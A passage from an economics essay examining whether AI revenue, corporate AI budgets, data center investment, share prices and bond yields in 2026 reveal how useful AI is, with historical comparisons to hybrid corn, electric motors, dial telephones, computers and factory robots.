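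Anthropic and OpenAI count revenue differently. When a customer buys their models through a cloud platform, Anthropic records the whole payment, while OpenAI records only what the platform passes on. If a customer pays $100 and the platform passes on $30, Anthropic would report $100 and OpenAI $30. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put OpenAI's run rate at $50 billion in October. Earlier reports of about $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full. Growth rates are safer to compare than revenue levels as long as neither company changes its method, but a shift of sales toward cloud platforms would distort them too.

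Growth then slowed. You and Bye noted in August that the combined figure nearly doubled in the first quarter but then took about four months to double again. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and 20% less than the company had hoped. Insiders blamed the disappointing debut of GPT-6.2 and said customers had not increased their spending.

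GPT-6.2 Astra was also the best model on *Humanity's First Exam*, which tests dependability on easy questions, but this did not bring OpenAI more money. The model's advantage on tests may have made little difference to customers' work. Customers may also have moved to competitors. Ramp's records offer some support for the second explanation, since the share of its customers paying SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, rose from 4.1% to 6.3% in October. But spending on OpenAI's tokens still grew 2.1% among Ramp's customers that month, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's, so customers did not move in large numbers to Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival.

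Falling prices probably explain more of OpenAI's flat revenue. If its prices fell by the 21% average that Ramp recorded for October, its customers would have had to use 27% more tokens to keep its revenue flat. Flat revenue at one company is therefore weak evidence that AI stopped becoming more useful in the autumn of 2026, and better evidence that customers didn't think the newest model was worth a bigger budget.

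The concentration of spending limits what one can learn from the total. If 1% of firms provide 80% of the business revenue, a rise from $30 billion to $105 billion mostly reflects what a few thousand technology and finance companies think of coding agents. They may well be right, but their purchases are weak evidence of what AI can do in hospitals or shops.

### Were the buyers rational and informed?

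A purchase suggests that the buyer expects the product to be worth at least its price. This inference depends on the buyer paying for the product themselves, knowing what they are getting and choosing freely. Several features of the AI market weaken these assumptions in different ways.

The most common objection to using spending as evidence is that prices are subsidized. ERE reports that OpenAI took in about $13 billion in 2025 against costs of $34 billion, and argues that companies are cutting jobs based on prices that can't last. Even when prices are below cost, though, spending indicates the minimum value customers expect. A firm that pays $20 for a service that costs $50 to provide still expects at least $20 of value from it, but its purchase doesn't show that the service is worth $50.

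A company can also lose money overall while making a profit on each sale. If, for illustration, $8 billion of OpenAI's costs had gone to running models for customers and the other $26 billion to research, new models and everything else, it would have earned $5 billion on its sales and still have lost $21 billion. In that case it could stop developing new models and keep selling the old ones at today's prices. ERE predicts that prices will rise as they did for Uber rides, but the price per token fell during 2026.

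Mandates are a more direct problem, because employees who are told to use AI may use it whether or not it helps. Some companies push employees to use AI as much as possible, and some employees respond by using tokens just to raise their counts, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Ramp itself got 99.5% of its staff to use AI, and its head of product has published advice on how to do the same. At a company with a goal like that, near-universal use is evidence that the campaign worked, but not necessarily that AI is useful.

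An engineer who gets help from $300 of AI a month might run another $700 of agents whose output she never reads, because her manager ranks the team by usage. The firm's bill is then $1,000, more than three times what it spends on AI that helps her. Managers may still have reasons for the ranking, such as getting people to learn the tools, so the bill reflects what they hope to gain from the policy. It is harder to meet a target for output with wasted usage. The software firm that He and colleagues studied set its goal in merged pull requests, so its rising AI bill at least came with twice as many finished changes per developer.

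It is hard to tell how much of the market's spending comes from tokenmaxxing. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, estimates that Meta was spending at least $50,000 a year per employee at list prices, after using 70 trillion tokens in February, but that it accounts for 3% to 5% of Anthropic's business. A sharp cut by one such company would therefore barely reduce Anthropic's revenue, but cuts by many at once would reduce it noticeably.

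Fear of missing out makes such simultaneous cuts more likely. A firm that buys AI because its competitors have, or because its investors keep asking about it, is acting on other people's beliefs. If ten firms test a tool carefully and a thousand others buy it because those ten did, the purchase records show 1,010 buyers, only ten of which tested the tool. Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as highly correlated, since so many are startups in the same few industries. Shared investors and fashions could explain the correlation, but so could AI being unusually good at the work these companies do.

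A cap on AI spending doesn't necessarily mean that AI isn't worth the money. ERE reports that Uber limited employees' AI spending in April, after using up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months. One of Uber's executives later called the costs harder to justify. But Uber's engineers, like OpenAI's researchers, don't pay for the AI they use, so some limit makes sense for any tool that charges by use, even a useful one.

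A cap can reduce value much less than it reduces spending. Suppose an employee's first $100 of AI each month is worth $500 to the firm, and the next four lots of $100 are worth $300, $150, $60 and $10. With no limit she uses all five, which costs $500 and brings in $1,020. A cap of $300 cuts spending by 40% but value by only about 7%, to $950, and raises the firm's net gain from $520 to $650. The cap shows that managers thought the last dollars were not worth spending, but it shows little about the first ones, which bring in most of the value.

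At the other extreme, ERE says that Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to help train AI, and some divisions of Nvidia spend more on AI than on salaries. Both companies profit from the AI boom, so they are unusual buyers. Ramp had written that very few firms, if any, spent as much on AI as on an engineer's salary. Spending among its top 1% has since moved much closer to that level.

### Why a renewal is better evidence than a first purchase

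A first purchase can make sense even when the buyer expects the product to fail. A firm of 50 people might try an AI subscription for three months at $20 a person per month, or $3,000 in total. If a working tool would be worth $60,000 a year more than it costs, the trial pays off on average when the chance of success is above 5%. Thousands of firms could sensibly buy on those terms even if each thought the tool would probably be useless.

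By the time a firm decides whether to renew, it has seen the tool at work and has little reason left to gamble on it. Continuing to pay, say, $1,000 a month makes sense only if the managers think the tool is worth at least that much. Renewals are imperfect evidence, because some firms renew out of habit or forget to cancel. Suppose 100 firms try a tool and it helps 40 of them. If 36 of those 40 renew, along with 12 of the other 60, the tool helps 75% of the firms that renew but only 40% of the firms that bought it. Adding users after the trial or moving to a more expensive plan is stronger evidence than renewing, because firms don't do either by forgetting to cancel.

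Most adoption figures don't separate trials from renewals. Ramp's index counts a firm as an adopter in any month it pays for AI, so a firm that tries a tool in October and drops it in November counts toward October's 56.8%. Kharazian and colleagues used a stricter three-month rule in their study of headcounts, but a single trial can last that long, and a firm that later stopped paying still counted as an adopter.

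Decisions that firms make after a few months of heavy use are more informative, even when the news reports them as setbacks. Uber saw how its engineers used AI without limits, and after four months it capped their spending instead of ending it. The original budget was a forecast made before that experience, so the amount Uber still allowed under the cap is the better guide to what the company thinks AI is worth.

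## Does the data center boom show that AI works?

Firms that renew an AI contract or cap their AI budget have already seen the tool at work, while companies that build data centers spend far more based on forecasts. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent over $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the full year. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the large cloud companies' spending at $154 billion in 2023 and forecasts about $1.1 trillion for 2027.

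Companies that develop AI mostly rent their computing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023. Anthropic's spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold.

These sums are only indirect evidence about the best AI models. The cloud companies' totals include warehouses and ordinary servers, and Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI computing power probably doesn't go to the leading AI developers.

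### What a builder has to believe

A typical data center that draws one gigawatt of power costs $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to run, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose the builder wants its money back within five years, with a 10% annual return. The yearly revenue R then has to satisfy

38 = (R − 0.9) × (1/1.1 + 1/1.1² + … + 1/1.1⁵),

which makes R about $10.9 billion.

The builder doesn't have to think this revenue is likely. If the data center would earn $20 billion a year in a strong market and $5 billion in a weak one, building it pays on average when the chance of a strong market is above 39%. So a company could build even if it thinks a weak market is more likely. The company is also forecasting sales of computing, which depend on how many people use AI and what they pay, as well as on how good the AI is.

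Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, treat capital expenditure as revealed preference. In their model, the amount of capital that companies want is proportional to their productivity. They estimate that the AI sector's productivity would have to rise by a factor of about 2.7 for the investment projected for 2027 to break even.

Investment rises much more than that, from $155 billion in 2022 to a projected $1,090 billion in 2027 at the five largest spenders, because companies have to add years' worth of capital quickly. For example, an industry with capital of 100, of which 20 wears out each year, has to invest 20 a year to keep its capital at 100, but 190 to raise it to 270 within one year. After that, it has to invest only 54 a year to replace what wears out. Investment would fall by 72% even though the technology had done everything its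 investors expected, so a future drop in data center construction would not by itself mean that AI had failed.

The factor of 2.7 is only as reliable as the assumption that companies invest to maximize their value and have sensible forecasts.

### Why a company might build more than it believes in

One reason to build data centers is fear of losing customers to a rival. Suppose two cloud companies each earn $50 billion a year, and capacity for AI costs $15 billion a year. If AI turns out to matter and only one company has the capacity, it will take $40 billion of the other's profit. Whatever its rival does, each company gains on average by building if it thinks the chance that AI matters is above 37.5%. If both think so, both build, neither takes any customers, and each earns $35 billion instead of $50 billion. Their spending is evidence that both take AI seriously, but the industry has gained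 nothing from it.

Managers also have reputations to protect. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), by the economists David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, explains why this might lead a manager to copy others against her own judgment. Skilled managers tend to see the same evidence, so they tend to make the same mistakes, while unskilled managers err at random. A failure shared with other managers can therefore be put down to bad luck, but failing alone makes a manager look incompetent.

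Some illustrative numbers show how strong this incentive can be. Suppose half of all managers are skilled, skilled managers all rely on one piece of evidence that is right 80% of the time, and unskilled managers are right half the time. A board that sees how two managers' decisions turned out, and assumes that each followed her own evidence, would put these odds on the first manager being skilled:

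| First manager's decision | Second manager decided the same | Second manager decided the opposite |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65% | 53% |
| Wrong | 46% | 13% |

Agreeing with other managers is better for a manager's reputation whether she is right or wrong. So if four cloud companies raise their budgets in the same quarter, the increases may reflect only one or two independent judgments.

Pay can have a similar effect. Suppose a project has a 40% chance of gaining $25 billion and a 60% chance of losing $20 billion, so that it loses $2 billion on average. An executive whose stock options are worth 0.1% of any gain, and nothing after a loss, expects to make $10 million from it. This applies less to a founder with a large stake, such as Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, who loses money along with the other shareholders.

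Suppliers can also pay for their own sales. If a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI developer that spends it all on the chip maker's products, both companies appear to be thriving before any user has paid for anything. The deal costs the chip maker less than $10 billion. If the chips cost $3 billion to make and nobody else was waiting to buy them, the chip maker only needs to believe its stake in the developer is worth more than $3 billion. Amazon has a broadly similar arrangement with Anthropic, in which it has invested billions of dollars. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 spending partly on Anthropic's commitment to use five gigawatts of Amazon's own chips.

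Outside investors also fund much of AI developers' demand for computing. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $6.8 billion on computing, about $2.7 billion of it to serve customers and $4.1 billion to develop models. The cloud company that rented out the machines counts both as sales, but only the spending on serving customers reflects what customers were willing to pay for AI. The spending on development is a bet on what later models will earn.

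### Why the builders might be right

Cloud companies know things about demand that outsiders don't, because they see customers' orders before anyone publishes a survey. Google, Microsoft and Amazon also sell computing to the companies that build the strongest models. Much of the money cloud companies spend on data centers is their own. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operations brought in $148.5 billion in cash, and capital spending used all but $1.2 billion of it, according to The Next Web (2026).

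Changes in the four companies' spending plans are more informative than the first announcements. In January the companies expected to spend at least $640 billion in 2026, and by October all four had raised their forecasts. They did so after seeing months of further orders, so the increase is more like a renewal than a trial purchase. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October, but Fitzgerald notes that this was because outside suppliers were late with capacity.

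If companies were building data centers only because their rivals were, we would expect some to sit idle, but there was little sign of that in 2026. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, even at record spending. In October, Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both announced strong growth in their cloud businesses (Miller, 2026, *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars*). The shortage makes it unlikely that companies were building only to match their rivals. It doesn't prove that users value AI enough to pay for all this compute, because some cloud customers were AI developers spending investors' money.

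However, the argument that these companies are spending their own cash has been getting weaker. Epoch AI found that capital spending at the five largest companies (the four above and Oracle) was growing about 70% a year, while their cash from operations was growing about 23%. If those trends continued, capital spending would exceed cash from operations in about the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, and Amazon has sold bonds, according to The Decoder.

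Borrowing doesn't weaken the evidence much, because Amazon has to repay its bonds whether or not the data centers make money. Selling shares spreads any loss over more people. Customers' advance payments weaken the evidence most, since they move the risk to the customers. Some Oracle customers pay in advance or supply their own chips, and Wachter and Wachter point out that Oracle's reported spending leaves out both.

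Leases have the opposite effect, because capital expenditure leaves out those that have been signed but have not yet begun. By March 2026, Microsoft had $196.6 billion of these leases, more than twice as much as nine months earlier.

### Shares fell while AI improved

Share prices reflect investors' beliefs sooner than construction does, and they fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. In late October, days before a Federal Reserve decision on interest rates, the Nasdaq had its largest one-day fall since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). On November 5 it fell another 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to the financial site 24/7 Wall St.

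Investors had not learned that AI was less capable than they thought. In the same two months, METR reported that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, and Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) described worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data center construction. Only the worry about returns has much to do with how useful AI is, and returns also depend on how much companies paid for their chips.

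Interest rates alone can move share prices this much. In a standard formula, a share is worth next year's dividend divided by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. A share that will pay $1 next year, with dividends growing 6% a year, is worth $50 if investors require 8%. If they require 8.5%, it is worth $40, a fall of 20% with no change in the company's prospects. Fast-growing companies are the most sensitive, because most of their value lies in distant profits.

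Share prices also affect how much companies can build. If Alphabet's shares lost a quarter of their value, it would have to sell a third more of them to raise the same $85 billion. Caballero (2026), in *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, models an economy in which temporary optimism raises share prices, which helps companies fund real capital. If the optimism fades early, the economy returns to where it started. If it lasts until companies have built enough, prices still fall, but the data centers remain and the economy stays on a path with more capital and higher wages. In this model, share prices that are too high for today's AI can still help bring about an economy that makes good use of it.

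### The interest-rate test

Data center spending and technology share prices depend on a few companies' profits, while interest rates depend on what people expect for the whole economy. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that long-term real interest rates (rates minus expected inflation) would be very high if investors expected AI to transform the economy soon.

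Their argument starts from a standard rule in economics,

r = d + s·g,

where r is the real interest rate, d is impatience (how much people prefer having something now to having it later), s is how much they dislike uneven consumption over time, and g is the growth rate of consumption. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save and good reason to borrow, so lenders can charge more. With d = 1% and s = 1, expecting growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expecting growth of 10% gives 11%. Growth of 30%, which Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%.

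Under the rule, fear that AI will kill everyone also raises interest rates. People who think they may not be alive in ten years have less reason to save, which acts like a higher d. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would add about five percentage points to the interest rate.

Comparing bonds of different lengths would roughly show when investors expect growth to speed up. If they were sure that growth would be 2% for ten years and 10% for the next twenty, a ten-year bond would still pay 3%, but a thirty-year bond would pay about 8.3%, the average rate over its life. Chow and colleagues studied inflation-linked bonds and forecasts from 89 countries and found that real interest rates were higher in countries and periods with higher expected growth.

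Chow and colleagues first made the argument in January 2023, when thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within thirty to fifty years or markets were badly underestimating it.

Low rates are good evidence against a consensus that explosive growth is near, but a minority view could easily go undetected. If investors put a 10% chance on 10% growth next year and a 90% chance on 2% growth, the same reasoning gives a rate of about 3.8% instead of 3%. Inflation policy and government borrowing can also move rates by that much.

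Asset managers disagree even about whether AI is pushing interest rates up or down. In June 2026, AllianceBernstein's *Proof Pending* (2026) took high long-term bond yields as a sign that the market expected AI to raise growth. PIMCO saw market evidence that AI was pushing rates down.

### Why faster growth might not raise interest rates

Uncertainty can cancel some of the effect, because people who don't know whether they will be rich or poor save more. Chow and colleagues give a version of the rule that allows for this,

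r = d + s·g − ½·s²·V,

where V is the variance of growth. With s = 1, cancelling the eight-point rise from 10% growth would take a V of 0.16, a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. That is enormous by the standards of ordinary economies, so in this simple version uncertainty is a weak objection.

It matters more in models that separate dislike of risk from dislike of uneven consumption. Wachter and Wachter assume that AI arrives in rare, unpredictable jumps and that people are quite averse to risk. In their model, long-term growth averages about 7% a year, yet the interest rate on safe bonds rises by only about half a percentage point. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises by about three points.

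Inequality may be a more serious problem. Suppose workers consume 60 of an economy's 100 units this year and owners of capital consume 40. Next year AI raises the total to 110, split 55 and 55. The economy grows 10%, but workers expect to consume 8% less, so by the rule they would lend at any rate above about −7%. If the owners can't borrow as much as they want, the workers' eagerness to save can keep rates low. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model by Caleb Maresca that works along these lines. In it, growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to near zero and the extra return on shares rises from 6% to over 20%.

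The rule also assumes that richer people value an extra dollar less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. If AI brings products that don't exist yet, such as a treatment that adds twenty healthy years of life, people might save more to afford them. Chow and colleagues accept this exception and another for people who care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbors', since nobody gets ahead when everyone grows richer together. Neither exception applies to the risk of extinction, which would still raise rates.

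### What happened to bonds when new models came out

The level of interest rates depends on so many things that it may be easier to look at how rates change when news about AI arrives. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They measured US government bond yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after.

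Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To find out how often chance would produce a fall that large, Andrews and Farboodi drew random dates from the same years 5,000 times. The result was significant at the 5% level in a window of 15 days on either side, even after they corrected for testing many kinds of bond, but not in the longer window.

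They also sorted the releases by whether forecasters on the website Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. Yields fell around the 17 releases that made forecasters expect faster progress, and didn't change significantly around the 13 that made them expect slower progress.

This is the opposite of what the simple rule predicts for good news about growth. Taken literally, a standard model would imply that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points, or 1.47 points over all 30 releases. That would remove most of the expected growth in an economy that grows about 2% a year, and it is hard to believe that anyone cut their forecasts that far because of chatbots.

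The releases may instead have reduced investors' fear of a catastrophe or their hope of limitless abundance, which would also lower rates. But it would be odd for news of faster progress to do that.

Other explanations are consistent with optimism about growth. One is inequality. If AI's gains go to wealthy people, who save much of what they earn, their saving would push rates down. Kung, Lustig and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, propose that faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi looked for signs of this in the price of insurance against a US government default and found no clear pattern.

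The sample has only thirty releases, and in 2025 they came so close together that the six-week windows overlapped. Leaving out certain sets of two or three dates also makes the result statistically insignificant, though yields still fall. Daniel Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download. If that is right, AI's total effect on interest rates may be small because these two effects cancel out.

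The bond study suggests that investors think AI could affect the whole economy, since government bonds have no direct connection to AI companies. It doesn't show which direction they expect the effect to take, so it weakens the argument that low rates point to slow progress.

### When data centers and interest rates disagree

In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still being asked why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations. Companies were committing hundreds of billions of dollars to AI, while bond investors seemed to expect ordinary economic growth.

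Builders can be right that AI will be very valuable even if bond investors are right that growth will not reach 10%, because the data centers can pay off with much slower growth. At the earlier ratio of $10.9 billion a year for every $38 billion invested, the $2.3 trillion that Vanguard's figures give for 2025 through 2027 would need revenue of about $660 billion a year. That is about 2% of US GDP, and the companies can earn it worldwide. Even if all of it were new American output that arrived over four years, it would raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, and interest rates by the same amount under the simple rule.

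Anyone who treats data centers as a bet on explosive growth faces this conflict. If AI reaches the level of Nobel Prize winners by early 2027, as Anthropic forecasts, such growth would probably follow within the life of a thirty-year bond, unless bottlenecks were severe. If the forecast is right and the simple rule holds, long-term bonds are badly overpriced. A rise in the thirty-year real rate from 3% to 8.3% would cut the value of a bond that makes a single payment at the end by 78%, so anyone sure of the forecast could make a large profit by betting against such bonds.

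Few people seem to be making this bet, which is evidence against the forecast, but not overwhelming evidence. The bet pays off only when other investors change their minds, which could take years, and it is worthless if AI causes a catastrophe. The people who know most about unreleased models may also be too few to move prices much in the market for US government bonds, which is one of the largest in the world.

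Cloud companies have better information than bond investors about demand for computing, so their spending is the better guide to whether businesses and AI developers will want much more of it over the next few years. Bond yields better reflect whether investors in general expect AI to transform the economy. Most of them don't seem to expect that yet, though the objections to the rule leave room for doubt. Neither spending nor yields measure what AI can do today. A company could fill every data center it builds by selling cheap, mediocre AI to a billion people, and a superb AI could leave interest rates unchanged if its benefits went mostly to people who are already wealthy.

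## Did hiring and spending reveal the true power of earlier technologies?

No one will know for years whether the data centers of 2026 will pay off. We already know how older technologies turned out, so we can ask what someone watching only hiring and spending would have concluded at the time, and whether they would have been right.

### Farmers who could count bushels

Hybrid corn is the best case for trusting buyers. Breeders make hybrid seed by crossing inbred strains, and companies first sold it on a large scale in the early 1930s. It yielded about 15% to 20% more than ordinary seed. Some regions switched within a few years, and others had barely begun by the late 1940s. The economist Zvi Griliches wanted to know why. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted an S-shaped curve to the data for each area,

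P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt)),

where P is the share of corn land under hybrids in year t, K is the final level, b is the speed of the switch and a fixes its starting date. If b is 1, an area goes from 12% to 88% of its final level in four years. If b is 0.5, it takes eight.

Farmers in different parts of the United States began planting hybrid corn at different times largely because good local seed became available at different times. Parts of Iowa and Illinois had planted 10% of their corn land with hybrids by 1936, while parts of Alabama and Georgia reached that share only after 1948. A hybrid that thrives in Iowa may do badly in Alabama, so breeders had to develop seed for each locality, and good southern hybrids appeared only in the mid-1940s. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) compares the date when each area reached 10% with the year when hybrids first clearly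 beat ordinary seed in local yield tests. The rank correlation is 0.93. Planting records alone could therefore have shown when hybrids began to work in each place almost as well as the field trials did.

Farmers also switched faster on better land, where they stood to gain more. A 15% gain is worth 7.5 bushels an acre on land that yields 50 bushels but only 3 on land that yields 20. Griliches gives two reasons: a bigger reward draws a quicker response, and people notice a bigger difference sooner. To illustrate the second reason, suppose yields vary from field to field by 5 bushels (one standard deviation) for reasons unrelated to the seed. For the average gap between paired fields to be twice its standard error, a farmer needs about 8 × 5²/d² pairs, where d is the true gain. That is 4 pairs for a gain of 7.5 bushels and 23 for a gain of 3.

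Farmers almost always tried hybrid corn seed on a small part of their land first, where they could see the result at harvest and would lose little if it failed. Where the seed wasn't profitable, farmers never fully switched to it. By 1959 hybrids covered nearly all the corn land in most of the Corn Belt, but only 30% to 60% in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were low and unpredictable.

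Griliches faced the objection that farmers on poor land adopted slowly because they were usually poor themselves. He replied that farmers on the western plains adopted slowly even though they were not poor. He also predicted that whenever farmers seemed to pass up a profitable technique, a closer look would show that it was less profitable than it appeared. Applied as a rule, this would make his theory impossible to refute, because every refusal to buy would count as proof of a bad product. The corn yield tests guard against this because they measured the seed independently of purchases.

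### Motors in factories that steam had shaped

*Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) points out that farmers could adopt hybrid seed without big changes in how they farmed. Electric motors, by contrast, required a different kind of factory.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the factory that electric motors had to fit into. One large steam engine or water wheel turned iron shafts that ran the length of each floor under the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole building.

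Factories probably first used electricity to drive machines in 1883. In 1889, electric motors supplied a little over 15,000 horsepower, or about 0.3% of the power that drove American factory machinery. In 1900 their share was still below 5%, according to the economist Paul David's 1990 essay on the dynamo and the computer, which the newsletter Faster, Please! quotes. By 1929 it was about 78%.

Factory spending in 1900 made electric motors look like a minor product, and in factories at that time they nearly were. Most early buyers replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms in 1895. Replacing only the engine saved little, and steam was often cheaper for large plants.

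The large gains came when engineers gave each machine its own electric motor. Without heavy shafts overhead, a factory could be a light, single-story building with its machines in the order the work required, and a repair in one department no longer stopped the others. But few owners would tear down a working plant to get these benefits. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) gives this as a main reason the gains were delayed until the 1920s.

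Some made-up numbers show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a steam-driven factory costs $100,000 a year to run and an electric one costs $80,000, while building and equipping a new factory of either kind adds $35,000 a year. An owner with a working steam plant pays $100,000 if he keeps it and $115,000 if he switches, so he keeps it. An owner who must build anyway pays $135,000 for steam and $115,000 for electricity, so he chooses electricity. Every new factory would use electric motors, but no working steam factory would convert. If factories last 40 years, the better technology would take 20 years to reach half of them.

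David and Wright found that total factor productivity in American manufacturing (output relative to labor and capital together) grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups. Motors were only part of the cause. Electricity had also become much cheaper, and the end of mass immigration from Europe had pushed up wages, which led firms to use labor more carefully.

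In 1889, printers and publishers owned over a quarter of the electric motor capacity in manufacturing because they needed cleanliness and steady speed. These purchases showed what motors were already good at, though total spending on motors gave almost no indication of what they would become.

### A company that understood the machine and still waited

AT&T took decades to replace its telephone operators with automatic switches. Ignorance or lack of money can't explain the delay, because the company ran most of the American telephone system, built its own equipment and had plenty of capital. In its early decades, operators connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. The dial system covered 32% of its network by 1930 and 60% by 1940, and AT&T replaced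 its last local operators in 1978.

Feigenbaum and Gross trace AT&T's delay in adopting automatic switches to different causes in different periods. Until about 1917, the switches weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s saved no money and didn't improve service, and the company tested almost continuously from 1907 until the switches matched human operators on speed and errors. During those years, its refusal to buy accurately reflected what the technology could do.

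The company also had to change nearly everything connected with a call. Operators helped confused callers, timed calls and wrote billing tickets. Customers in big cities asked for an exchange by name, which nobody could dial until AT&T put letters next to the numbers. The company had to print new directories and teach the public to dial, and regulators had to approve any change in prices.

After 1919, market size mattered most in determining when AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches. A system with n subscribers has n(n − 1)/2 possible connections, so a city with 45,000 telephones has about a billion, and operators there struggled. Operators in small towns coped well, so replacing them with machines saved AT&T little. The slow spread of mechanical switching after 1940 therefore reflects the number of small towns in America more than the quality of the switches.

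Hiring would have misled an observer even more. AT&T's engineers expected automatic switching to cut the need for operators by 70% to 80%. Yet the telephone industry had roughly 140,000 operators in the 1920 census and nearly 190,000 in 1930, even though dial service had spread to a third of AT&T's network by then. Telephone use was growing so fast that the company needed more operators even as it automated their work. Feigenbaum and Gross, in *Answering the Call of Automation*, found that the switch to dial eventually eliminated most of these jobs.

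### Computers and the productivity J-curve

Spending on computers came early, whereas spending on motors and dial telephones had come late. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote in *The New York Times* that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American output per hour grew by about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, roughly half the rate of the postwar decades, while companies filled their offices with computers. Economists called this puzzle the Solow paradox.

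Part of the answer is that computers were everywhere but still made up a small share of the economy. In growth accounting, an input's contribution to growth is roughly its share of national income times its growth rate. If computers generated 1% of national income and their stock grew 25% a year, they would add only a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth, even if every computer was well worth its price.

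The rest has to do with investment that accountants don't record. Suppose a firm's 100 employees each make one unit a month. For a year, the firm takes ten of them off production to redesign its work around a new computer system. Monthly output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls 10%. The firm is building a better way of working, but nobody records that as output. Once all 100 employees return to production, they make 115 units a month, and measured productivity is 15% above where it began. The records understate productivity while the firm is investing, and overstate it afterward because they include the extra output but not the investment that produced it.

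Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. They estimated that, counting such hidden investments in computers and software, the level of American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures. The pattern also fits the factories that McElheran and colleagues studied. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (Zeng, Wang and Sun, 2025) reports that those factories lost 2% of their productivity after adopting AI.

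The productivity gains from computers did eventually appear, with output per hour growing by close to 3% a year from 1995 to the mid-2000s. The Federal Reserve economists Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel attributed about two-thirds of the acceleration in the late 1990s to information technology, including faster progress in making computers. The companies that bought computers in the 1980s were right that the machines would matter, even though the gains had not yet appeared, as Solow observed.

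But the J-curve is a risky excuse for falling productivity, because a good investment and a bad one can look the same during the dip. A firm that has bought something useless also spends money, disrupts its work and becomes less productive.

### Purchases whose gains never came

In the 1980s, under chairman Roger Smith, General Motors spent tens of billions of dollars on new plants and automation and formed a joint venture with the Japanese firm Fanuc to make robots. Some robots at its new plant in Hamtramck, Michigan, painted each other instead of the cars. GM's share of the American car market fell from about 46% to about 35% over the decade.

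In 1984 GM began a cheaper experiment when it reopened a closed plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture with Toyota, using mostly the same workers, Toyota's methods and fairly ordinary machinery. The MIT researcher John Krafcik calculated that this plant needed about 19 hours of labor to assemble a car, compared with 31 at a conventional GM plant in Massachusetts and 16 at a Toyota plant in Japan. Reorganizing the work produced a large gain with few robots.

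Robots did become standard in car factories, mainly for welding and painting, so GM was right about what they could eventually do. But it was wrong about what they would do for the company in the 1980s. A car plant takes years to build and debug, and GM was rich enough to go most of a decade without having to admit the mistake.

Expert systems, an earlier kind of AI, show how a sound purchase can lead to many poor ones. An expert system applies rules that programmers wrote down after talking to specialists. The best known was XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used from 1980 to check that customers' computer orders included all the right parts. By 1986 it had processed about 80,000 orders, and estimates of the savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year. Digital could see within weeks whether a computer had arrived without its cables, so it had good reason to trust the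 system.

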